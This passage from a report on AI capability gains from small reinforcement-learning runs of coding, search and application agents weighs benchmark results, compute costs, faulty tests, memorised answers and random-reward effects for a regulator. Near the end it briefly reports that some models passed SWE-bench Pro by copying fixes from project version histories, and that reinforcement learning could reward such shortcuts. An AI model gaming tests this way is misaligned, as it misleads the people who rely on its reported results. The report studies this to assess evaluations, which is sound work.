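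The remaining 3.6 points are about 1.2 standard deviations if each score comes from a single attempt per task. The same two models also differed little in other tests. When a selector picked the best of eight attempts, the scores were 70.2% before reinforcement learning and 70.8% after. The main test blocked commands that show a project's version history, because the history can contain the real fix. With those commands allowed, the scores were 57.0% and 58.4%. The reinforcement-learning model also used more of its 150-turn limit, so some of its advantage may come from longer attempts. The same procedure raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to 33.4%, a gain of about two standard deviations.

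The group also tried DeepSWE's rule of excluding unfinished episodes from the weight updates, but in their run the reward fall until training collapsed. They think the rule failed because their model had already learned from long expert episodes and was working on harder tasks. Nearly a quarter of the episodes that ran out of time or turns contained a working fix, so the group submitted whatever the agent had at that point and gave half the usual reward if it passed. Golubev and colleagues also warn against the exclusion rule, because many overlong episodes come from an agent stuck in a loop, and an agent that gets no penalty for looping may do it more often.

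Published recipes evidently don't transfer cleanly between models, so someone who tries a recipe on a newer base model may have several failed runs before it works.

### More steps or a better reward

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training Qwen3-14B for longer could make up for a weak recipe. They used a similar set of tasks to DeepSWE and the same 512 episodes per step. Each run took six to eight days on 64 A100s, or 9,216 to 12,288 GPU-hours.

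With the ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the model scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 270 steps and 32.1% after 400. The extra 130 steps required 66,560 more episodes. Over those steps, its score fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of 300 other coding problems, and from 7.1% to 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. All of these changes could be noise, so the model seems to have learned most of what it could learn from this recipe by step 270.

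The alternative reward uses groups in which every attempt fails, which provide no training signal under ordinary GRPO. The model being trained compares pairs of its own failed attempts and judges which made more progress towards the fix. The training program turns these judgements into small bonuses and penalties of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one. With this reward, the model reached 33.2% after 270 steps and 34.7% after 400. The judging made training take about 20% longer, so 270 steps took about as long as 324 ordinary ones, still fewer than 400.

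The gap between 33.2% and 32.1% is too small to show on its own that the new reward is better. Wu and colleagues tested each trained model three times but don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, and a change of seed can shift a score by a point or two. All nine of their comparisons across three benchmarks favoured the new reward, which is better evidence, though those comparisons involve only a few trained models. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, no better than the ordinary reward. The judge also sees a correct solution to each training task, so the new reward contains information that the ordinary one lacks.

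### A run of a few hundred GPU-hours

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, report much smaller runs with better controls. Their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, came out in February 2026 and was already a competent coding agent. Each run lasted 80 steps, with eight episodes on each of 16 tasks per step, for a total of 10,240 episodes, a tenth of DeepSWE's total. A run took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours, or one to two days on one machine with eight AMD MI355X chips. The group repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

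They wanted to know whether errors in the training tasks affect what an agent learns. They took tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of bugs from real software projects, and built four training sets of 512 tasks each. The first set contained original tasks. The second contained tasks whose tests had passed an audit, and it matched the first in difficulty. The third was the first set with each task the base model never solved swapped for one it sometimes solved. The fourth was the second set with extra tests to catch wrong fixes.

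The group used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose the best checkpoint from each run and tested on 397 others. They also tested on SWE-bench Pro, which differed from the training in its programming languages, scaffold and turn limit. The table gives the mean pass@1 of three runs and the standard deviation between them.

| Training set | Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro | Steps at the chosen checkpoint |
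|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2 ± 2.1% | 53.5 ± 2.1% | 20–30 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 ± 2.1% | 51.4 ± 3.0% | 40–80 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 ± 1.1% | 56.2 ± 1.3% | 60–70 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 ± 1.0% | 57.3 ± 3.7% | 40–80 |

Training on audited tasks added 5.4 points on Verified, nearly four times the standard error after accounting for both the seeds and the noise in the base model's score. It added 2.4 points on Pro, about one and a half standard errors, which is only suggestive evidence that the gain carries over to another scaffold. Training on the original tasks added 3.0 points on Verified and nothing on Pro, which would not count as a meaningful gain under the conditions set out earlier.

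The audited and original task sets differ in 198 of their 512 tasks. Averaged over the two benchmarks, each of the three runs on audited tasks gained more than any of the three runs on original tasks. If the sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in twenty.

Training on the original tasks helped at first, but the model lost most of the gain by the end of the run. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the base model scored 46.8%. The score rose to 52.5% by step 30, then fell to 48.0% by step 80, when the run ended. Training on audited tasks gave a score of 53.0% at step 80.

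### How wrong reward labels mislead a run

A SWE-Gym task pairs a bug report with tests that programmers wrote for their own fix. SWE-Gym's creators checked that this fix passes the tests and that the unrepaired code fails them, but a different correct fix may still fail. In one task, the bug report is about a program that should raise an error when someone removes a permission that doesn't exist. The test also requires the exact sentence "No policy is associated with the given resource", which isn't in the report. The base model solved this task in none of eight attempts, and in seven of eight after the auditors added the sentence to the report.

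Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for requirements like this. When either model suspected one, a model had to confirm it by writing a fix that followed the report but failed the test. By this method, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that a correct fix could fail. Two of the researchers independently checked 45 of the suspect requirements, and both agreed with the models on 33, so the true share may be lower.

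The effect on training depends on how often the model passes a faulty test. In the original training set, 74% of the tasks the base model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty tasks it never solved mostly just wasted compute, since they made up 11% of the groups in training but less than 1% of the groups with unequal rewards.

Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do more damage, because they change its weights. One task, based on a bug report, is to add a warning about an outdated way of using a function, but the hidden test accepts only one particular wording. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two used the required wording and passed, while four others failed only because they phrased it differently. The version of GRPO used here subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two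 successes had an advantage of +0.75 and all six failures had −0.25. The update therefore made four apparently good fixes less likely because of their wording. Faulty tasks like this made up 17% of the original training set and a fifth of the groups with unequal rewards.

People often clean a training set by dropping the tasks that the model never solves. This saves compute but doesn't remove the errors that affect the weights, which may be why the third training set did no better on average than the original.

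Tests can also pass a fix that is wrong. The auditors could prove that 26% of the distinct passing fixes the base model produced on audited tasks were wrong. They wrote new tests that caught about a quarter of such fixes, but adding them did not detectably change the benchmark scores. The benchmarks have the same weakness, so an agent that learned to write fewer wrong fixes might not score higher.

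The audit probably cost more than the training. Zhang and colleagues put its cost at at least $1.30 per task in language model fees, or about $2,900 for the 2,265 tasks that entered it. At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for DeepSWE, the longest training run would cost about $800. The audit also ran on other companies' computers, so a count of the training chips would not include it.

### Weak and strong starting points

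The table lists the coding runs. Scores are pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified just before and just after reinforcement learning. Hardware counts assume 30% utilization. Token counts assume 30,000 tokens per episode, except for the runs by Wu and colleagues, which use about 18,000, the average for their 14B agent in testing. A dash means the table gives no figure.

| Run and base model | Fine-tuning before the run | Tasks | Steps × episodes per step | GPU-hours | Hardware count (FLOP) | Token count (FLOP) | Before → after |
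|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | on its own successes | 7,249 | over 100 × 1,000–3,000 | undisclosed (128 H200s) | – | at least 2 × 10²¹ | 20.5% → 39.0% |
| DeepSWE, Qwen3-32B | none | 4,500 | 200 × 512 | 9,216 (H100) | 1.0 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | 23.0% → 42.2% |
| SA-SWE-32B, Qwen3-32B | none | – | – | under 4,600 (inferred) | under 5 × 10²¹ if on H100s | – | 24.4% → 39.4% |
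| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, ordinary reward | none reported | 4,578 | 270 × 512 | 9,216–12,288 (A100) | 3–4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ | – → 31.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, ordinary reward | none reported | 4,578 | 270 × 512 | 18,432–24,576 (A100) | 6–8 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²⁰ | – → 34.4% |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | on stronger models' episodes | – | – × 128 | – | – | – | 27.6% → 33.4% |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | on stronger models' episodes | – | – × 128 | – | – | – | 57.8% → 61.4% |
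| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, audited tasks | none | 512 | 80 × 128 | 168–401 (MI355X) | 0.5–1.1 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 57.2% → 62.6% |

The three large gains, of 15 to 19 points, all come from 2025 runs that started with agents solving between a fifth and a quarter of the benchmark. The two runs that started above 57% gained 3.6 and 5.4 points. Strong agents have fewer failures left to correct, which explains only part of the difference. DeepSWE's run also eliminated a larger share of its base model's failures, about a quarter, compared with about an eighth for the best-controlled run on Qwen3.5-9B and about a twelfth for the larger SWE-Master run.

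The starting model seems to matter more than the year of the run. Wu and colleagues published in 2026 but used Qwen3 models from 2025. Their text gives no scores from before training, but in other scaffolds Qwen3-14B scored 18% and Qwen3-32B scored 23–24%. Compared with those scores, their ordinary runs gained about 13 and 11 points, which is much closer to the 2025 results than to the other 2026 results.

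A weak start doesn't guarantee a large gain. SkyRL-Agent-14B started at 18% and gained 3.6 points. The smaller SWE-Master model started at 27.6% and gained 5.8 points, perhaps because imitating expert episodes had already taught it much of what reinforcement learning would have taught it.

A more serious complication is that the runs on Qwen3.5-9B had a tenth as many episodes as DeepSWE's, so that model may have gained less because it trained less. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train an old and a new base model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, and none of these groups did that.

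The benchmark may also understate what strong agents gain. According to an OpenAI audit that Zhang and colleagues cite, most of the Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that may reject valid solutions. An agent that already solves most of the sound tasks can't raise its score much, however much it improves. Newer models' starting scores may also be too high, because the benchmark has been public since 2024 and some of its problems may have been in their training data.

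Even so, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher before these runs than all three 2025 agents did after theirs, including one with eight times as many parameters. The tests used different scaffolds and slightly different sets of tasks, but the gap is at least 15 points. By 2026, someone who wanted a coding agent as good as DeepSWE could download a smaller model instead of doing their own reinforcement learning.

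## The record of small runs: search, tool calling and computer use

A tool-only rule targets general agents, and a model that only repairs software is a narrow agent, so it matters whether small runs also work on other multi-step tasks and whether training on one kind of task helps with another. The largest gain in the record was outside coding, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated applications. A run of about 2,690 GPU-hours raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on it by 51 points. Runs on search, mathematics and databases used much shorter episodes and gained less.

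### Search agents

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write search queries while working through a question. The scaffold looks up each query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds three passages to the model's input and lets the model continue until it answers or runs out of turns. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. The training objective normally excludes the retrieved passages, and including them lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 43.1% to 34.3%.

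The group trained on questions from two datasets and tested on those two and five others. The table gives the average score over all seven for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Model prompted to search as it likes, no training | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| One automatic search per question, no training | 30.4% | 27.0% |
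| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.1% | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 38.5% | 32.5% |

Training improved the 7B model's score by 17.9 points over prompting alone. But the untrained model used the search engine so badly that a program that always searched once beat it by almost ten points, so more than half of the gain was available without training. The 41% improvement that Jin and colleagues advertise is relative to this automatic search and is for a model that started without instruction tuning. That model reached 43.1%, which is 12.7 points above the automatic search.

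The 3B model gained less, and it may have got worse on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require several facts. Prompting alone scored 32.0% and the trained model scored 26.4%, a drop of only about one standard deviation. The 3B model that started without instruction tuning scored 8.8%.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, repeated the search experiment with their own training software and reached 45.9% from the same 7B base model. The 10.9-point lead they claim is over Jin and colleagues' GRPO run, which scored 35.0%. Their lead over the run that used the older proximal policy optimization is 2.8 points. The two GRPO runs used the same base model and the same kind of search engine but scored 11 points apart, so implementation details can matter about as much as the training itself. Jin and colleagues also found that GRPO learned faster than the older algorithm but that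 its reward collapsed if training went on too long.

Searching the live web is harder than searching a stored encyclopedia. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions with access to Google results. It scored 32.0% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, compared with 23.3% for the same model prompted to search. The published scores all fit a test of 103 questions. If that was its size, correct answers rose from 24 to 33, or about 1.4 standard deviations. The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, is slightly stronger. The score rose from 4.6% to 7.8%, about two standard deviations if the test had 500 questions, as the scores suggest.

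### Running code and querying databases

Mathematics is a popular setting for teaching a model to use tools, because the model can write a short Python program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes two methods from that year. ToRL applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, while ReTool first fine-tunes the model on synthetic examples of reasoning with code.

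The gain from adding the tool is small. Jiang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models on six mathematics tests. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a tool averaged 58.2%. With the tool, ToRL averaged 61.1%, and their own two runs averaged 61.7% and 62.2%. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so a difference of three or four points is little more than one standard deviation. These runs are also barely agentic, since Jiang and colleagues allowed only one tool call per episode in training.

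In the database runs, the agent had to turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and could try out queries before submitting one. Training raised the score on the Spider benchmark to 83.9%, from 73.4% for the base model without tools. But after a few dozen training steps, the agent was making far fewer test queries. Jiang and colleagues think it had learned to predict the results of simple queries and no longer needed to run them.

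A model that could zoom in on parts of an image similarly stopped using the tool within a few steps unless the reward included a bonus for using it. Its score still rose from 70.4% to 78.8% with a reward for accuracy alone, and to 82.7% with the bonus. An agentic run can therefore improve a benchmark score while making the model use its tools less. The web-search agent, by contrast, searched much more as training continued, presumably because it couldn't memorize the web.

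### AppWorld: long tasks in many applications

AppWorld simulates nine applications with about 100 users. An agent operates the applications by writing Python code, reading the output and writing more, often for dozens of turns. Automatic tests then check whether the applications ended up in the right state. The benchmark has 90 training tasks, a normal test set of 168 tasks and a challenge set of 417, which involves applications that never appear in training.

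*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can improve an agent with little training data. Its method, LOOP, used 24 scenarios with three tasks each and six attempts per task. The resulting agent, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by nine points. The agent scored 72.6% on the normal set and 47.2% on the challenge set.

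Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, got better results with a smaller model. They trained Qwen3-14B for 90 steps, with no fine-tuning beforehand. At each step, the model attempted each of the 90 training tasks 32 times, for a total of 2,880 attempts per task. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed all the tests.

| Qwen3-14B | Normal set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
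| Before training, 100 turns | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| After training, 50 turns | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| After training, 100 turns | 83.2% | 66.1% |

These are averages over four attempts per task, while the group's leaderboard score of 86.9% comes from a single attempt per task. With equal turn limits, training added 50.8 points on the normal set and 46.4 on the challenge set. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model in late 2025, scores 83.9% on the normal set with a simple scaffold.

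The run took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. Pu and colleagues don't name the chip, but if it was an H100, the hardware count at 30% utilization is 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. They logged 3.47 billion tokens, and their version of GRPO keeps a reference copy of the model, so each token takes ten FLOP per parameter. The token count is therefore about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixth of the hardware count. They also report 80% utilization for the model being trained, but this presumably covers only the weight updates.

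A smaller version of the run better shows how little compute is enough. With eight attempts per task instead of 32, and everything else unchanged, the model scored 63.1% on the normal set with a limit of 50 turns. Under the same limit, the base model scored 22.8% and the full run reached 79.5%. A quarter of the episodes produced about 70% of the gain. If GPU time fell in proportion, the smaller run took about 670 GPU-hours. Each version was trained only once, but a 40-point gain is too large for a different random seed to explain.

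### Why some tasks cost more than others

Jiang and colleagues trained agents for six kinds of task with the same software, so their settings are easy to compare. The counts in the last column are based on the assumptions that the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and that every episode reached its length limit. True counts would be lower if episodes ended sooner. The counts exclude attention and any rereading.

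| Kind of task | Tool turns allowed | Episodes per step | Limit on tokens per episode | Token count for 100 steps (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python | 1 | 2,048 | 4,096 | at most 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Search in stored Wikipedia | 2 | 8,192 | 8,192 | at most 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Database queries | 5 | 1,280 | 8,192 | at most 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Web search | 5 | 2,048 | 10,244 | at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Image inspection | 3 | 1,024 | 32,768 | at most 2 × 10²⁰ |
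| Software repair | 100 | 256 | 32,768 | at most 6 × 10¹⁹ |

Episode length varies by a factor of eight, but developers compensate by running fewer episodes when each one is long. The software-repair agent had the longest episodes and one of the lowest token counts.

GPU-hours vary more because they include waiting. On eight H100s, Jiang and colleagues needed 66 seconds to generate a batch of mathematics episodes and 98 seconds for a batch of web-search episodes. If those batches were the size used in training, generating 100 of them would take about 15 GPU-hours for mathematics and 22 for web search. A web-search batch took 193 seconds when every episode had to wait for the slowest tool call in the batch, so removing that wait saved nearly half the time. It saved less than a quarter of the time on mathematics, where the tool is a quick local program.

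Counting the whole run, an AppWorld episode took about 37 GPU-seconds and a DeepSWE episode took nearly five and a half GPU-minutes, about nine times as much. The AppWorld model has less than half as many parameters, and its episodes averaged 13,400 tokens, compared with the 30,000 assumed for DeepSWE. These two differences together account for a factor of about five. Faster environments may explain much of the rest, since an AppWorld episode doesn't need its own copy of a codebase and a project's test suite.

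The base model's success rate also affects the cost, since GRPO needs groups with both successes and failures. Pu and colleagues write the chance of such a group as

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. For a task that the model solves one time in twenty, going from eight attempts to 32 raises P from 34% to 81%. When successes are rare, the number of attempts needed for a given P is roughly proportional to 1/p. A task that the model solves one time in a hundred would need about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of a useful group.

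The number of attempts per task may explain why the two AppWorld studies disagree. The LOOP study left out the hardest training tasks because they seemed to do harm. Pu and colleagues found that leaving them out lowered the score by six points. With LOOP's six attempts, a task that the model solves one time in twenty gives a useful group only about a quarter of the time. With 32 attempts, the hardest tasks kept supplying useful groups long after the model had mastered the easy ones. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the six-point difference comes from one training run each.

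All of these runs also depended on an automatic check of success, which a faulty environment can spoil. Pu and colleagues' earlier runs stalled near 47% because their AppWorld environment was silently corrupting episodes. After they stabilized the server, comparable recipes reached 73–74%. They now drop any episode in which the server crashed, so that the model isn't penalized for it. The 2,690 GPU-hours exclude those earlier runs.

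The lack of a reliable check is one reason to be careful about extending these results to agents that click and type in a web browser or on a desktop. AppWorld agents operate applications through code, and Pu and colleagues limit their claim to such environments. They say they haven't established it for browser control, graphical interfaces or open-ended research. Working with screens would probably also take more compute per episode. Jiang and colleagues gave their image-inspection agent the same token limit as their coding agent, although it could take only three turns instead of 100.

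### Whether the training carries over

Small runs help with unfamiliar tasks of the same kind. The 7B search agent that started without instruction tuning beat automatic search by 13.3 points on the two datasets it trained on and by 12.5 points on the five it didn't. On AppWorld, the gain was nearly as large on the challenge set, which includes unfamiliar applications, as on the normal set.

The AppWorld training also carried over to longer episodes. The model trained with a limit of 50 turns, and doubling that limit at test time, with nearly twice the context, raised its challenge score from 54.6% to 66.1%. The extra turns helped most on the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar applications. They also raised the untrained model's score on the normal set by almost ten points, so training doesn't explain all of the improvement.

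But the tools stayed the same in these tests. The search agent used the same search engine for every dataset, and the AppWorld agent wrote Python for every application. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of task, and they don't report whether the search agent got better at databases or the database agent at search. Their results show that one training package can produce several specialized agents with little compute, but not that a small run on one tool produces a general agent, which is what a tool-only rule would forbid.

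Pu and colleagues also report that their method transfers to software repair. They tested this in a new training run with a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,639 coding tasks, so the result does not show a transfer of skill. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, which is still below the 57.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model before any such training, on 397 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Pu and colleagues had turned off the model's reasoning mode and given it only a shell and 80 turns, which may explain the low starting score. The 16.6-point gain may therefore partly be recovery from unfavourable test conditions. It also suggests that the small gains of newer models in the coding record depended on their starting scores, and not just on how new they were.

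### The runs compared

The table uses the same units as the one for coding runs. The token count for the smaller AppWorld run assumes episodes as long as those in the full run, and the count for software repair assumes 30,000 tokens per episode. The starting scores for the two search runs come from the untrained model with search. The starting score for mathematics comes from the instruction-tuned version of the model with Python.

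| Run and base model | Tasks | Steps × episodes per step | GPU-hours | Hardware count (FLOP) | Token count (FLOP) | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia search | – | over 100 × – | – | – | – | 20.6% → 38.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, web search | 1,000 | – × 2,048 | – | – | at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ per 100 steps | 23.3% → 32.0% (GAIA) |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | – | – × 2,048 | – | – | at most 5 × 10¹⁹ per 100 steps | 53.3% → 61.7% |
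| LOOP, Qwen2.5-32B, AppWorld | 72 | – | – | – | – | – → 72.6% |
| Pu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, AppWorld, 32 attempts | 90 | 90 × 2,880 | 2,690 | 2.9 × 10²¹ if on H100s | 5 × 10²⁰ | 32.4% → 83.2% |
| Pu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, AppWorld, 8 attempts | 90 | 90 × 720 | about 670 (inferred) | 7 × 10²⁰ if on H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | 22.8% → 63.1% |
| Pu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, software repair | 5,639 | 260 × 1,024 | – | – | 7 × 10²⁰ | 31.3% → 47.9% |

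None of these runs has passed all three parts of the standard for a meaningful gain, because none of the groups tested its agent in a second scaffold. The full AppWorld run comes closest. Its gain is much larger than sampling noise and extends to unfamiliar applications. On the normal set, training cut the average number of attempts per success from about three to 1.2. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the model's score on separate development tasks was still improving at step 90, long after it should have learned to write valid commands.

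The search agent's gain is also much larger than noise would explain, and it extends to new questions, but automatic search provides much of the same gain without training. The GAIA result and the advantage of tool use in mathematics could both be due to chance. On the database and image tasks, the agents scored higher but used their tools less, so it is hard to count their gains as improvement at multi-step tasks.

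## How much of the gain comes from the run itself

A score can rise sharply after a small run even if the run taught the model very little. The benchmark may be faulty, or the model may already have had the ability but used it unreliably. Most of the gain may also come from someone else's earlier training. An inspector would have less reason to worry about small runs if the benchmark were faulty, but more reason if the model needed only a little training to become an agent.

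### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Most of the coding results rest on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 and stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that the task description doesn't. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

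If anything, these faults make the large gains look smaller. They affect scores both before and after training, and they mostly cause correct fixes to fail. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no agent could pass any of them, DeepSWE's rise from 23% to 42% of all 500 tasks would be a rise from 28% to 50% of the other 418.

Remembered answers are a bigger concern, because the benchmark's bugs and fixes come from public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three commercial models about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could recall the original fix or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its written reasoning from the release notes of a later version of the software.

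A model that remembers a fix learned it before the run, so the memory raises the starting score too. But training could make the model better at using what it remembers, which would look like a gain in skill. OpenAI tested only commercial models, so its evidence doesn't show how much the Qwen models remember. Golubev and colleagues provide the best check on the runs described earlier. They tested on problems from May and June 2025, months after the release of their base model, and reinforcement learning still added 10 to 14 points, which memory of the fixes can't explain.

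OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some of the faults inflate scores because the tests are weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks have this fault, while the agent review found it in 4.1%. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

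Reinforcement learning could teach that shortcut, since it rewards whatever passes the tests. Song and colleagues' agent shows no sign of it, because access to the version history didn't raise its score. Zhang and colleagues' gain was inconclusive, and they measured it on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, so the 30% estimate may not apply to it.

### Gains from random rewards

Results from mathematics also raise doubts about how much of the gain depends on rewarding correct answers. In one experiment, researchers gave rewards at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a right answer. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on problems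 from a 2025 competition.

One explanation is that the Qwen model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

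Other researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm or to the model's strength. GRPO's limit on how far each update can move a token's probability may favour habits the model already has. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Memorization can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards greatly improved OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems it could not have memorized. In one test they replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. In both cases the model had no valid problem to learn from, so the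 successful runs must have made it better at using something it already knew. The best run isn't typical, though, and random rewards can also leave a model no better than before.

For agents, this means that scoring higher than the base model doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. Zhang and colleagues account for this by comparing training sets with each other. Any benefit from training itself should appear with both the original and the audited tasks, but the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 higher on Pro. At least that much seems to come from more accurate rewards. The audited runs beat the base model by 5.4 points on Verified, so more than half of that gain could have other causes.

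The measurements of the large gains are reliable. Golubev and colleagues' agent improved on problems newer than its base model, DeepSWE improved in a second scaffold, and the AppWorld agent improved on applications that were not in its training. Song and colleagues' 3.6-point gain from reinforcement learning is much less certain. These three checks don't show whether the runs created an ability or brought out one the model already had.

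### New ability or better use of old ability

Reinforcement learning may merely draw out existing ability, since GRPO can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each problem allowed only a few attempts, but fewer when it allowed many. On this view, the run made the model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

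Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite. After prolonged training, their models solved problems that the base models did not solve even with many attempts, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. If that is right, a long enough run can extend what a model is able to do.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in the same experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 8,192 answers per step. On mathematics tests, training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, even though it had been trained only on mathematics.

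Whether pass@1024 rose or fell also depended on the model and the training data. On BoxNet, Gemma's pass@1024 rose but its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the change in its pass@1024 on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. An auditor therefore can't infer from pass@1 whether a model's pass@1024 has risen or fallen.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question from each stage. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected under the first view. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions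 directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which is much faster.

That doesn't prove that the strategies were new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. In the binary-search example, the base model may have used the method rarely before training made it the usual choice.

Their mathematical model shows how both results could arise without any new strategies. It treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out:

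chance of success = sum over strategies of (chance of choosing the strategy × chance that it works)

Training changes how often the model chooses each strategy. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and pass@N is the average of this chance over all problems. The largest effects on pass@1024 therefore come from problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises p from 0.05% to 0.5%, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to 99%. If training shifts the model towards strategies that don't work on this problem and p falls from 0.5% to 0.01%, the chance falls from 99% to 10%. In both cases, pass@1 for the problem changes by less than half a percentage point.

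So a change in pass@1024 can't show whether a run created an ability. The experiments also used single answers, and the distinction is harder to draw for agents, whose tasks take many steps. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It would complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would probably all fail. If training on easier tasks raised the rate for each step to 90%, the model would complete the task 12% of the time, even though the base model could already do every step.

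### Why elicitation is enough to worry a regulator

Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model already has, and it can matter as much for enforcement as teaching a new one. A user can exploit a model's pass@1024 only by making 1,024 attempts and having a way to recognize the right one. This may be feasible for a puzzle with an automatic check, but an agent that sends emails or moves money can't undo its failed attempts.

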